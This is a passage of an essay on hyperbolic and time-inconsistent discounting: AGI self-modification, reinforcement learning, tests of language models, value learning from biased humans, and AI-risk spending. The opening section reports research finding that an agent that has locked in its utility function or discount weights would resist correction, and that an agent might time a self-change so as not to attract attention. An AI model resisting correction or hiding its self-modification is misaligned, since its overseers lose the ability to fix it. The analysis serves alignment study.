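Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, work out the alteration for an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's. The AGI discounts with k = 1 and faces the choice between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday it can change its weights from 1/(1+t) to 1/(1+t+m), where t is the delay from the present and m is the time since the change. On Tuesday m is 1, so the 16 is worth 8 (weight 1/2) and the 30 is worth 10 (weight 1/3). These are the same values as on Monday, so the agent waits for the 30. This one change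 settles every later choice, whereas a pigeon in Ainslie's experiment had to peck a key on each trial.

The repair makes the agent consistent, but its discounting is still not exponential. The repair fixes the preferences the agent has when it makes the change. If the agent had made the change on Tuesday, it would have fixed a preference for the 16. The repaired agent also becomes more patient over time. On the day of the change, it will wait an extra day only for a reward at least twice as large. Nine days later, a reward 10% larger is enough, and after 99 days, 1% larger is enough. Anyone who predicted its later behaviour from its first choices would badly underestimate how long it would wait.

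Miller and Yampolskiy think an AGI whose utility function emerged unpredictably would almost certainly start out time-inconsistent, because most ways of discounting are. This inference is weak because, by Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, discount weights of any shape are consistent if the agent attaches them to fixed dates. Consistency therefore depends on whether the agent instead keeps re-measuring delay from the present as time passes. Training also selects some kinds of agent over others, and counting the possible discount functions doesn't show which.

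They also give reasons why an inconsistent agent might not modify itself. It may lack the ability or permission, dislike altering itself, or have some other way to bind its later choices. It may also judge that now is a bad time because the change would take too many resources or attract attention. The agent also needs a reliable clock to make the change, since it must know m. These are mostly practical obstacles, which a sufficiently capable agent might overcome.

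A different sort of obstacle appears in the work of Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. They give an agent the power to make any change to itself at any time, and prove what it will do under three ways of valuing the future:

- An agent that judges future events by whatever utility function it will have then wants to replace that function with one that gives every outcome the top score. A chess player of this kind would stop caring about chess.
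- An agent that doesn't foresee how a change will affect its later actions is indifferent to changing, so it may damage itself by accident.
- An agent that foresees the effects and judges them by its current utility function makes only harmless changes, meaning that its later choices are still the best ones by its original standard.

The proof does not apply directly to Miller and Yampolskiy's agent, because Everitt and colleagues assume a fixed exponential discount factor. But the two conditions in the last case help to show which hyperbolic discounters would want the repair. The agent must foresee the reversal and judge Tuesday's choice by Monday's weights. A naive agent sees nothing to fix, because on Monday it expects to wait on Tuesday anyway. An agent that judges Tuesday's choice by Tuesday's weights has no motive either, since by those weights taking the 16 is correct. Miller and Yampolskiy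 treat the second condition as true by definition, because they define a utility function as what the agent seeks to maximize. Yet an agent could care now about its later selves getting what they will want, much as a parent can care about a grown child's wishes without sharing them.

The argument for self-repair holds for a sophisticated agent that sides with its present self and can easily make the change, but it doesn't show that capable agents in general will become consistent. Consistency also isn't always good for the designers. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent that protects its current utility function will resist correction if that function is wrong. An agent that had frozen the wrong discount weights would resist correction too.

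### Discounting in reinforcement learning

Most artificial agents with an explicit discount function discount exponentially. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring a high total discounted reward. The designer sets the discount factor γ. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

*Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) explains that the discount factor γ serves several purposes. It can express a preference for early rewards or represent the chance that the task will end, and it also makes learning more stable by reducing the influence of distant, noisy rewards. As γ approaches 1, value estimates become more variable and learning slows. A designer may therefore choose a low γ for an agent that is meant to care about the long run, so γ is poor evidence of how the designer wanted the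 agent to weigh early and late rewards.

A constant γ also keeps the calculation simple. At every step, the value of a situation is the next reward plus γ times the value of the situation that follows. With hyperbolic weights and k = 1, the factor for one step of delay rises from 1/2 at the first step to 10/11 at the tenth, so no single γ works for every step.

In 2019 William Fedus and colleagues found a way round this by building the hyperbola out of exponentials. When k = 1,

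1/(1+t) = ∫ γ^t dγ,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. This is the average over unknown hazard rates from Sozou's argument in another form. The agent learns a separate set of values for each of several discount factors, each by the standard method, and adds them up with suitable weights. It then picks the action with the highest total.

Moghimi and colleagues object that this agent uses the same weights at every step, as if each moment were the first. Its plans therefore rest on one set of preferences and its later actions on another. They fix this by multiplying the weight on each γ by γ^t after t steps and rescaling the weights to add up to 1. In the 16-or-30 example, all values of γ have equal weight on Monday. On Tuesday each has a weight proportional to γ, and the discount for one more day becomes

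∫ γ² dγ / ∫ γ dγ = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3.

The agent compares 16 with 20 and waits. The agent that learns about its hazard rate by surviving until Tuesday compares the same values, and Miller and Yampolskiy's repaired agent compares 8 with 10, which are in the same proportion. All three apply Monday's relative weights on Tuesday. Moghimi and colleagues say their method assumes precommitment to the objective set at the start of an episode (one complete run of a task). The agent needs to know how much time has passed, and each new episode resets its clock.

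They tested the method on 50 Atari video games, with k = 0.05, ten discount factors and three training runs per game. The table compares their agent's scores with those of four other agents.

| Compared with | Games in which the consistent agent scored higher | Median improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent hyperbolic agent | 39 of 50 | 18.1% |
| The same agent, also told the time | 33 of 50 | 8.0% |
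| Agent that learns ten discount factors but acts on the largest | 36 of 50 | 17.0% |
| Exponential agent, γ = 0.99 | 40 of 50 | 51.3% |

The second row is the fairest test of consistency, because both agents receive the same information. Its smaller gain suggests that some of the improvement in the first row comes simply from having a clock. Neither exponential agent had a clock, so the last two rows don't show that hyperbolic discounting is better for playing games.

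Moghimi and colleagues also report that their method captures preference reversals, but this claim is harder to accept. In a simulated investment problem, an agent could pay for one goal halfway through or save for a later one worth twice as much. Over 30 periods, the hyperbolic agent took the early goal in 44% of runs, and an exponential agent with γ = 0.99 did so in 28%. With these settings, the wait between the goals cuts value by 30% under hyperbolic discounting and by 14% under exponential discounting, so steeper discounting alone could explain the difference. The method also commits the agent to its opening weights specifically so that it doesn't reverse its preferences during a run.

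### Measuring discounting in language models

Developers do not write a discount function for money into a large language model. If they use a discount factor in training, it applies to steps of the training task and does not directly specify how the model should value delayed money. Any discounting in the model's answers comes from what it has learned, so researchers have to infer it from the model's choices, as they do with people.

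GPT-4o chose between $1,000 immediately and another sum after a delay of 1 to 60 months. At each delay the later sum ranged from $500 to $30,000, and the amount at which the model was equally likely to choose either option showed how much it discounted later money. The resulting discount curve fits a hyperbola closely and an exponential poorly. Across a wider set of models, a hyperbola fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones, though this comparison excluded models whose answers produced no consistent curve.

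The models made all these choices from the same point in time, so the choices show a discount rate that falls with delay but not a preference reversal. The same is true of the answers Thaler collected from people.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, came closer to testing for reversals. They gave language models sixteen questions that psychologists had used to document human biases, including one on hyperbolic discounting. People typically wait for the larger of two rewards when both are far off but take the smaller one when it is immediate. Each model answered 100 times. GPT-4, released in 2023, never gave the human-like answer. Among three models from 2024, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave it every time, and Llama 3 70B gave it 93 times.

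Bini and colleagues suggest that models give human-like answers to questions about preferences partly because developers train them on human feedback. That can't be the whole explanation here, since GPT-4 had such training too. The question may also have been in the models' training data, because it comes from a well-known 2002 review of research on time preference. Unlike answers from a hundred people, a hundred answers from one model show only that it responds reliably to one wording, and it might respond differently to another. All four models are now several generations old, so the figures are a poor guide to the systems of late 2026.

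The test also doesn't measure time inconsistency directly. When a question needs two scenarios, Bini and colleagues put both in one prompt and tell the model to treat them separately, so the model considers a near pair of rewards and a distant pair at the same time. In Dasgupta and Maskin's terms, this can show greater patience about distant pairs, but not whether the model would reverse its choice between one pair of rewards as time passes.

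It is also unclear whose preference the answers express. A language model has no use for $1,000, so when asked which sum it prefers, it may give the answer a person would probably give. When Bini and colleagues told models to think as rational investors, the share of human-like answers to the preference questions fell by about 4 percentage points. This figure is an average over six questions, most of them about risk, so it may not hold for discounting.

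A model that picks $1,000 now over a larger sum later for itself might advise a user with savings to wait and a user with an overdue bill to take the money now. This advice wouldn't show how the model, working as an agent, trades a quick result against a better one that takes longer. To test the agent for time inconsistency, a researcher could record its plan for a long task, let it reach the point where a shortcut becomes available, and check whether it keeps to the plan when it has learned nothing new.

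## Human discounting in value learning and in judgements of AI risk

An assistant that learns what people want by watching them has to separate what they value from how they choose. One person who eats a doughnut every afternoon may think it well worth eating, while another may plan every morning to skip it and eat it anyway. A good assistant would treat them differently, although their behaviour looks the same.

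The usual method is inverse reinforcement learning, inferring what an agent values from what it does, given a model of how it chooses. The standard model is that people pick the best option, apart from some random error. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn which routes travellers prefer, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. But they also point out that several reward functions (rules that give each outcome a value) can explain the same behaviour, a problem economists share when they estimate preferences from choices. Temptation makes this worse because it isn't random and pushes people in the same direction every time.

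### Inferring preferences and biases together

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. An algorithm that assumes people choose what they value could predict the smoking very well and still be wrong about what the smoker wants.

Their solution is to infer the preferences and the bias together. They define a large set of possible agents that differ in their tastes, their beliefs, how steeply they discount and how much random error they make. Some don't discount, and the rest discount hyperbolically and are either naive or sophisticated. The algorithm calculates how likely each agent would be to act as the observed person did, then uses Bayes's rule to find which agents are most probable.

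They illustrate this with a small town that has a vegetarian cafe and two branches of a doughnut shop. Alice takes the shortest route to the cafe, but it passes a doughnut shop and she goes in. If she had wanted a doughnut all along, she could have gone to the other branch, which was nearer. The algorithm therefore infers that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must prefer the cafe to the doughnuts, but not by enough to resist them when she passes the shop. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the shop and reaches the cafe, as a sophisticated agent would. The algorithm can infer a conflict in their preferences from these routes, but it would have had no evidence of one if Alice had walked straight to the nearer branch.

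Evans and colleagues compared the algorithm with human judges. A group of 120 people who had already seen evidence that the walker liked the cafe rated temptation as the best explanation of both routes. Two smaller groups without this evidence more often suggested a false belief, such as not knowing about the nearer branch, or an ordinary preference. In a third experiment, the walker chose the doughnut shop twice and the cafe once. The algorithm gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the cafe, and 54% of 50 people said the walker preferred it.

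The split of 27 people to 23 is too close to even to show that people generally reason like the algorithm. It does show that many of them didn't assume the walker preferred the more frequent choice. Agreement with human judges also can't show that an inference is correct, because the walker is fictional and has no real preferences to check it against.

Later work has tried other models of how people plan. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) allow for people looking only a limited distance ahead, which can change with the situation. They used data from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated highway. Their method predicted the next action correctly 65% of the time on the road and 72% on the highway, compared with 55% and 63% for a standard method. A program that copied people's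 actions without inferring any reward did better, at 69% and 79%, so better predictions are weak evidence that a method has found what people value.

### The gym example

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, ask how much an observer could learn even with unlimited data. In their example, a person can buy a gym membership (reward −1), then exercise (−16), and then enjoy the benefit (+30). At either of the first two steps, the person can instead go home for a reward of 0. The person discounts hyperbolically, with k = 1 per step.

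At the start, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it is better than going home. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. Their behavior depends on how they deal with this reversal.

| Type of agent | What it does | Value as judged at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Buys the membership, then goes home | −1 |
| Sophisticated | Goes home without buying | 0 |
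| Resolute | Buys the membership and exercises | 1 |

An observer who knew that the person was naive, and knew their exact discount function, could still get their values badly wrong. The observer might mistake them for a naive discounter who enjoys having a membership, mildly dislikes exercise and gets no benefit from it.

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | −1 | +1 |
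| Exercise | −16 | −1 |
| Later benefit | 30 | 0 |
| Value of buying, judged at the start | 1 | 1 |
| Value of exercising, judged once a member | −1 | −1 |

Both people buy the membership and go home. Even if they sometimes make mistakes, and make serious ones less often than minor ones, they will both make the same mistakes equally often, so more data from the gym won't help to tell them apart. But suppose an assistant plans for them more patiently, using exponential discounting with γ = 0.9. Exercising is now worth −16 + 27 = 11 to the first person, who should do it, but still −1 to the second, who shouldn't.

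Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. They assume that every run of the task ends within a fixed number of steps and that the person behaves like a noisy version of one of the three types. Suppose an observer uses the inferred reward to plan with a different discount function. If the observer's function differs from the person's at any delay that can arise, there is some environment in which the person's behaviour leaves the reward too ambiguous to find the right policy. If the functions differ at the first step of delay, this happens in every environment except those where the agent's actions never affect which situation it reaches next, apart from the end of the task.

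These results don't make value learning hopeless, because they concern behaviour in a single environment. Offering both people the benefit without the exercise would distinguish them, since the first would take it eagerly and the second wouldn't care. An observer might also doubt that anyone enjoys owning a gym membership they don't use, but that assumption, though sensible, comes from prior beliefs about people and not from the behaviour.

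The observer can also get the discount rate wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) proves that, for standard models with exponential discounting, even a small error in the assumed rate removes any guarantee that the inferred reward is close to the true one. Estimates of human discount rates vary widely, so some error is almost certain. In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022), Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl developed a way to estimate the discount function itself from a series of decisions, but they tested it only on simulated problems.

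### Which self should an assistant serve?

Even if an assistant knew the first gym-goer's rewards and discount function exactly, it would still have to decide whether to get them to the gym or help them cancel. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) describes this dilemma for AI companions, which could satisfy a user's immediate preferences or challenge them for the user's long-term benefit. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) measured language models' time preferences in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, partly because assistants might nudge users towards short-sighted choices.

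The simplest policy is to serve the user who is giving instructions now. This respects people's authority over their own lives and stops an assistant from overruling them based on an uncertain inference. But it can also leave users vulnerable to their own impulses. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) shows this with a mathematical model in which a user decides rationally whether to open a recommendation, but impulse determines how long they stay. The algorithm is designed to keep them as long as possible. Suppose tempting videos hold the user for 40 minutes and useful ones for 10. The user must turn down the tempting ones more than three-quarters of the time, giving up some enjoyment each time, before recommending useful ones produces more viewing time.

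Shirali proves that steering the algorithm is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead. The rest end up serving the algorithm's goal, so the people who most need to steer it are the least likely to manage it. Adding a low-effort button for signalling lack of interest makes steering worthwhile for less patient users too.

Another policy is to side with the user's earlier plan. This seems right for someone who joins a gym intending to exercise, is reluctant when the time comes, and would later be glad to have gone. But earlier plans aren't always wiser. The user may have hurt a knee since joining, and an assistant that sees only a missed session can't easily tell whether the user has lapsed or has a good reason to stop.

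Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that an assistant should not pick one fixed set of preferences to satisfy, because people's short-term wants, goals, identities and values all change over time, partly through using AI. They want the assistant to support changes that the user endorses on reflection and to protect the user from manipulation. This gives weight to considered judgement without assuming that the earlier self is always right. However, an assistant that can change what people want may also change what they endorse, so their later approval is not enough to show that the influence was acceptable.

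An assistant could also let users bind themselves. Before buying the membership, the user could tell the assistant how hard to push and what would count as a good excuse. The assistant would then act on an explicit request instead of a guess about the user's real values. This would mainly help sophisticated users, since naive ones don't expect to need it.

### Does hyperbolic discounting explain neglect of AI risk?

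One possible reason people don't do more about AI risk is that they discount future harms hyperbolically. But as at the gym, several motives could produce the same behaviour. The table shows how much weight a future harm keeps under different discount functions. The last row uses the k implied by the answers Thaler's respondents gave about money over ten years.

| Discount function | Harm in 1 year | In 10 years | In 100 years |
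|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 3% a year | 97% | 74% | 5% |
| Exponential, 5% a year | 95% | 61% | 0.8% |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.05 per year | 95% | 67% | 17% |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.57 per year | 64% | 15% | 1.7% |

At 3% a year, a harm ten years away keeps 74% of its weight, so steady discounting at this rate explains little neglect of a danger that may be only a decade away. Over a century the shape of the curve matters more, but it works against the claim, because a hyperbolic discounter gives the far future more weight than an exponential discounter who starts out equally impatient. The curves in the second and third rows have the same first-year discount, yet after a century the hyperbola leaves 17% of the weight and the exponential less than 1%.

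The last row is more favourable to the claim. Someone who discounted their own death as Thaler's respondents discounted money would give a disaster in ten years only 15% of its full weight. But the cause would be their overall impatience, since an exponential discounter who gave it the same 15% would neglect it just as much.

Present bias makes a more distinctive prediction: like Crawford's exerciser, people may keep planning to act next year. With β = 0.6, as in Laibson's example, every future harm loses 40% of its weight. Voters with this bias might support a safety law that takes effect in two years, then ask for a delay when the date arrives. If they oppose the law whatever its starting date, present bias is probably not the main reason.

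### Discounting future generations

A person can also care less about people who will live later, which is pure time preference applied across generations. Yudkowsky argued against this in 2008. If each year reduces the importance of welfare by 5%, saving one person from torture today is worth letting about 168 people be tortured a century from now. At the same rate, a civilisation spread across the Milky Way in 100,000 years would have a weight of about 10^−2,227 relative to the present Earth.

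Yudkowsky also pointed out that, at the same rate, saving Giordano Bruno from being burned at the stake in 1600 would have been worth burning more than 1.2 billion people in 2008. Few people would accept that, so he concluded that people don't really hold such a discount rate. He thought valuing people less because they live later was a form of discrimination.

Economists have reasons to discount that don't depend on valuing later people less. Money invested at 7% a year roughly doubles in ten years, so it is worth paying only about $508,000 today for a benefit worth $1 million in ten years. Yudkowsky accepted adjustments for such opportunity costs, and for the chance that a catastrophe destroys the resources first. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, report that US agencies have used rates of 2% to 7%, which they justify by both opportunity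 cost and people's time preference. Time preference is the weaker justification when the costs fall on later generations, who have no say. Opportunity cost is also a limited justification in the case of extinction, because no investment can compensate the people who died.

Uncertainty about the right discount rate also gives the far future more weight. If annual rates of 1% and 7% are equally likely, the weights on a benefit a century away are 37% and 0.1%, which average about 18.5%. A constant rate of only 1.7% would give the same result. As with an unknown hazard rate, this needn't involve time inconsistency.

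### What is worth spending without counting future generations

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) finds that the case for spending more on AI risk does not depend on people not yet born. US agencies typically value preventing one death at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of GDP per head. Pure time preference therefore does not explain why spending on AI risk is low.

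Jones's main example assumes a 1% chance that AI causes human extinction in about ten years. It also assumes that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. With no weight on future generations, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the average was 8.1%, although a third of the runs gave zero because the risk was too low or too hard to reduce. The exact percentages are very uncertain because nobody knows how effective the spending would be.

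Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion for the United States with a more modest proposal. They assume that a $400 billion package against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters would cut the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points over a decade. Even at a 7% discount rate, the benefit in American lives saved is worth $646 billion, about $517 billion of it to people alive today. But they allot at most $10 billion of the package to AI safety and governance, so the total is weak evidence about AI spending in particular.

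Jones's formula can also be used to roughly compare explanations for neglect. In the main example, the first dollar of spending brings benefits worth about $3. The next table shows what happens when one assumption changes at a time. In the discounting rows, only the weight on a harm ten years away changes.

| Assumption | Benefit from the first dollar |
|---|---|
| Main example, discounting at about 1% a year | $3.00 |
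| Discounting at 3% a year | $2.50 |
| Discounting at 7% a year | $1.70 |
| Present bias, β = 0.6 | $1.80 |
| Hyperbolic discounting, k = 0.57 per year | $0.50 |
| Extinction risk of 0.1% instead of 1% | $0.30 |

Ordinary discounting and moderate present bias reduce the benefit of spending, but some is still worthwhile. No spending is worthwhile for someone whose impatience is very steep, or for someone with an ordinary attitude to time who believes the risk is only 0.1%.

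### Beliefs and incentives

Disbelief is a serious alternative to discounting as an explanation for why people do little about AI risk. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, published in 2024, whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Shulman and Thornley warn that researchers' answers in an earlier survey changed implausibly with small changes in wording. Someone who distrusts such figures may do little about AI risk however much they care about the future. Polls that measure only whether people are worried can't distinguish doubt about the danger from a lack of concern about later harm.

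Political and commercial incentives can also lead companies and governments to neglect AI risk, even if they are perfectly patient. A company that makes AI safer pays the cost itself, but most of the benefit goes to others. Shulman and Thornley add that competitors in a race may cut corners, and that whoever most underestimates the danger is likely to deploy a system first.

The response to Covid-19 shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. Jones notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Present bias could explain why the response to AI risk has been weaker, because the virus was an immediate threat. But people could also see that the virus was killing others, so they had much less reason to doubt the danger.

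No study appears to have measured how individuals discount and compared the results with their attitudes to AI risk. In a useful study, researchers would also ask each person how likely they think a disaster is and when they expect it. They could then ask whether the person would prefer a safety measure to start now or in two years, and ask again two years later. If people who chose the later start then wanted to postpone it, without having changed their minds about the danger or learned anything else new, that would be evidence of time inconsistency.
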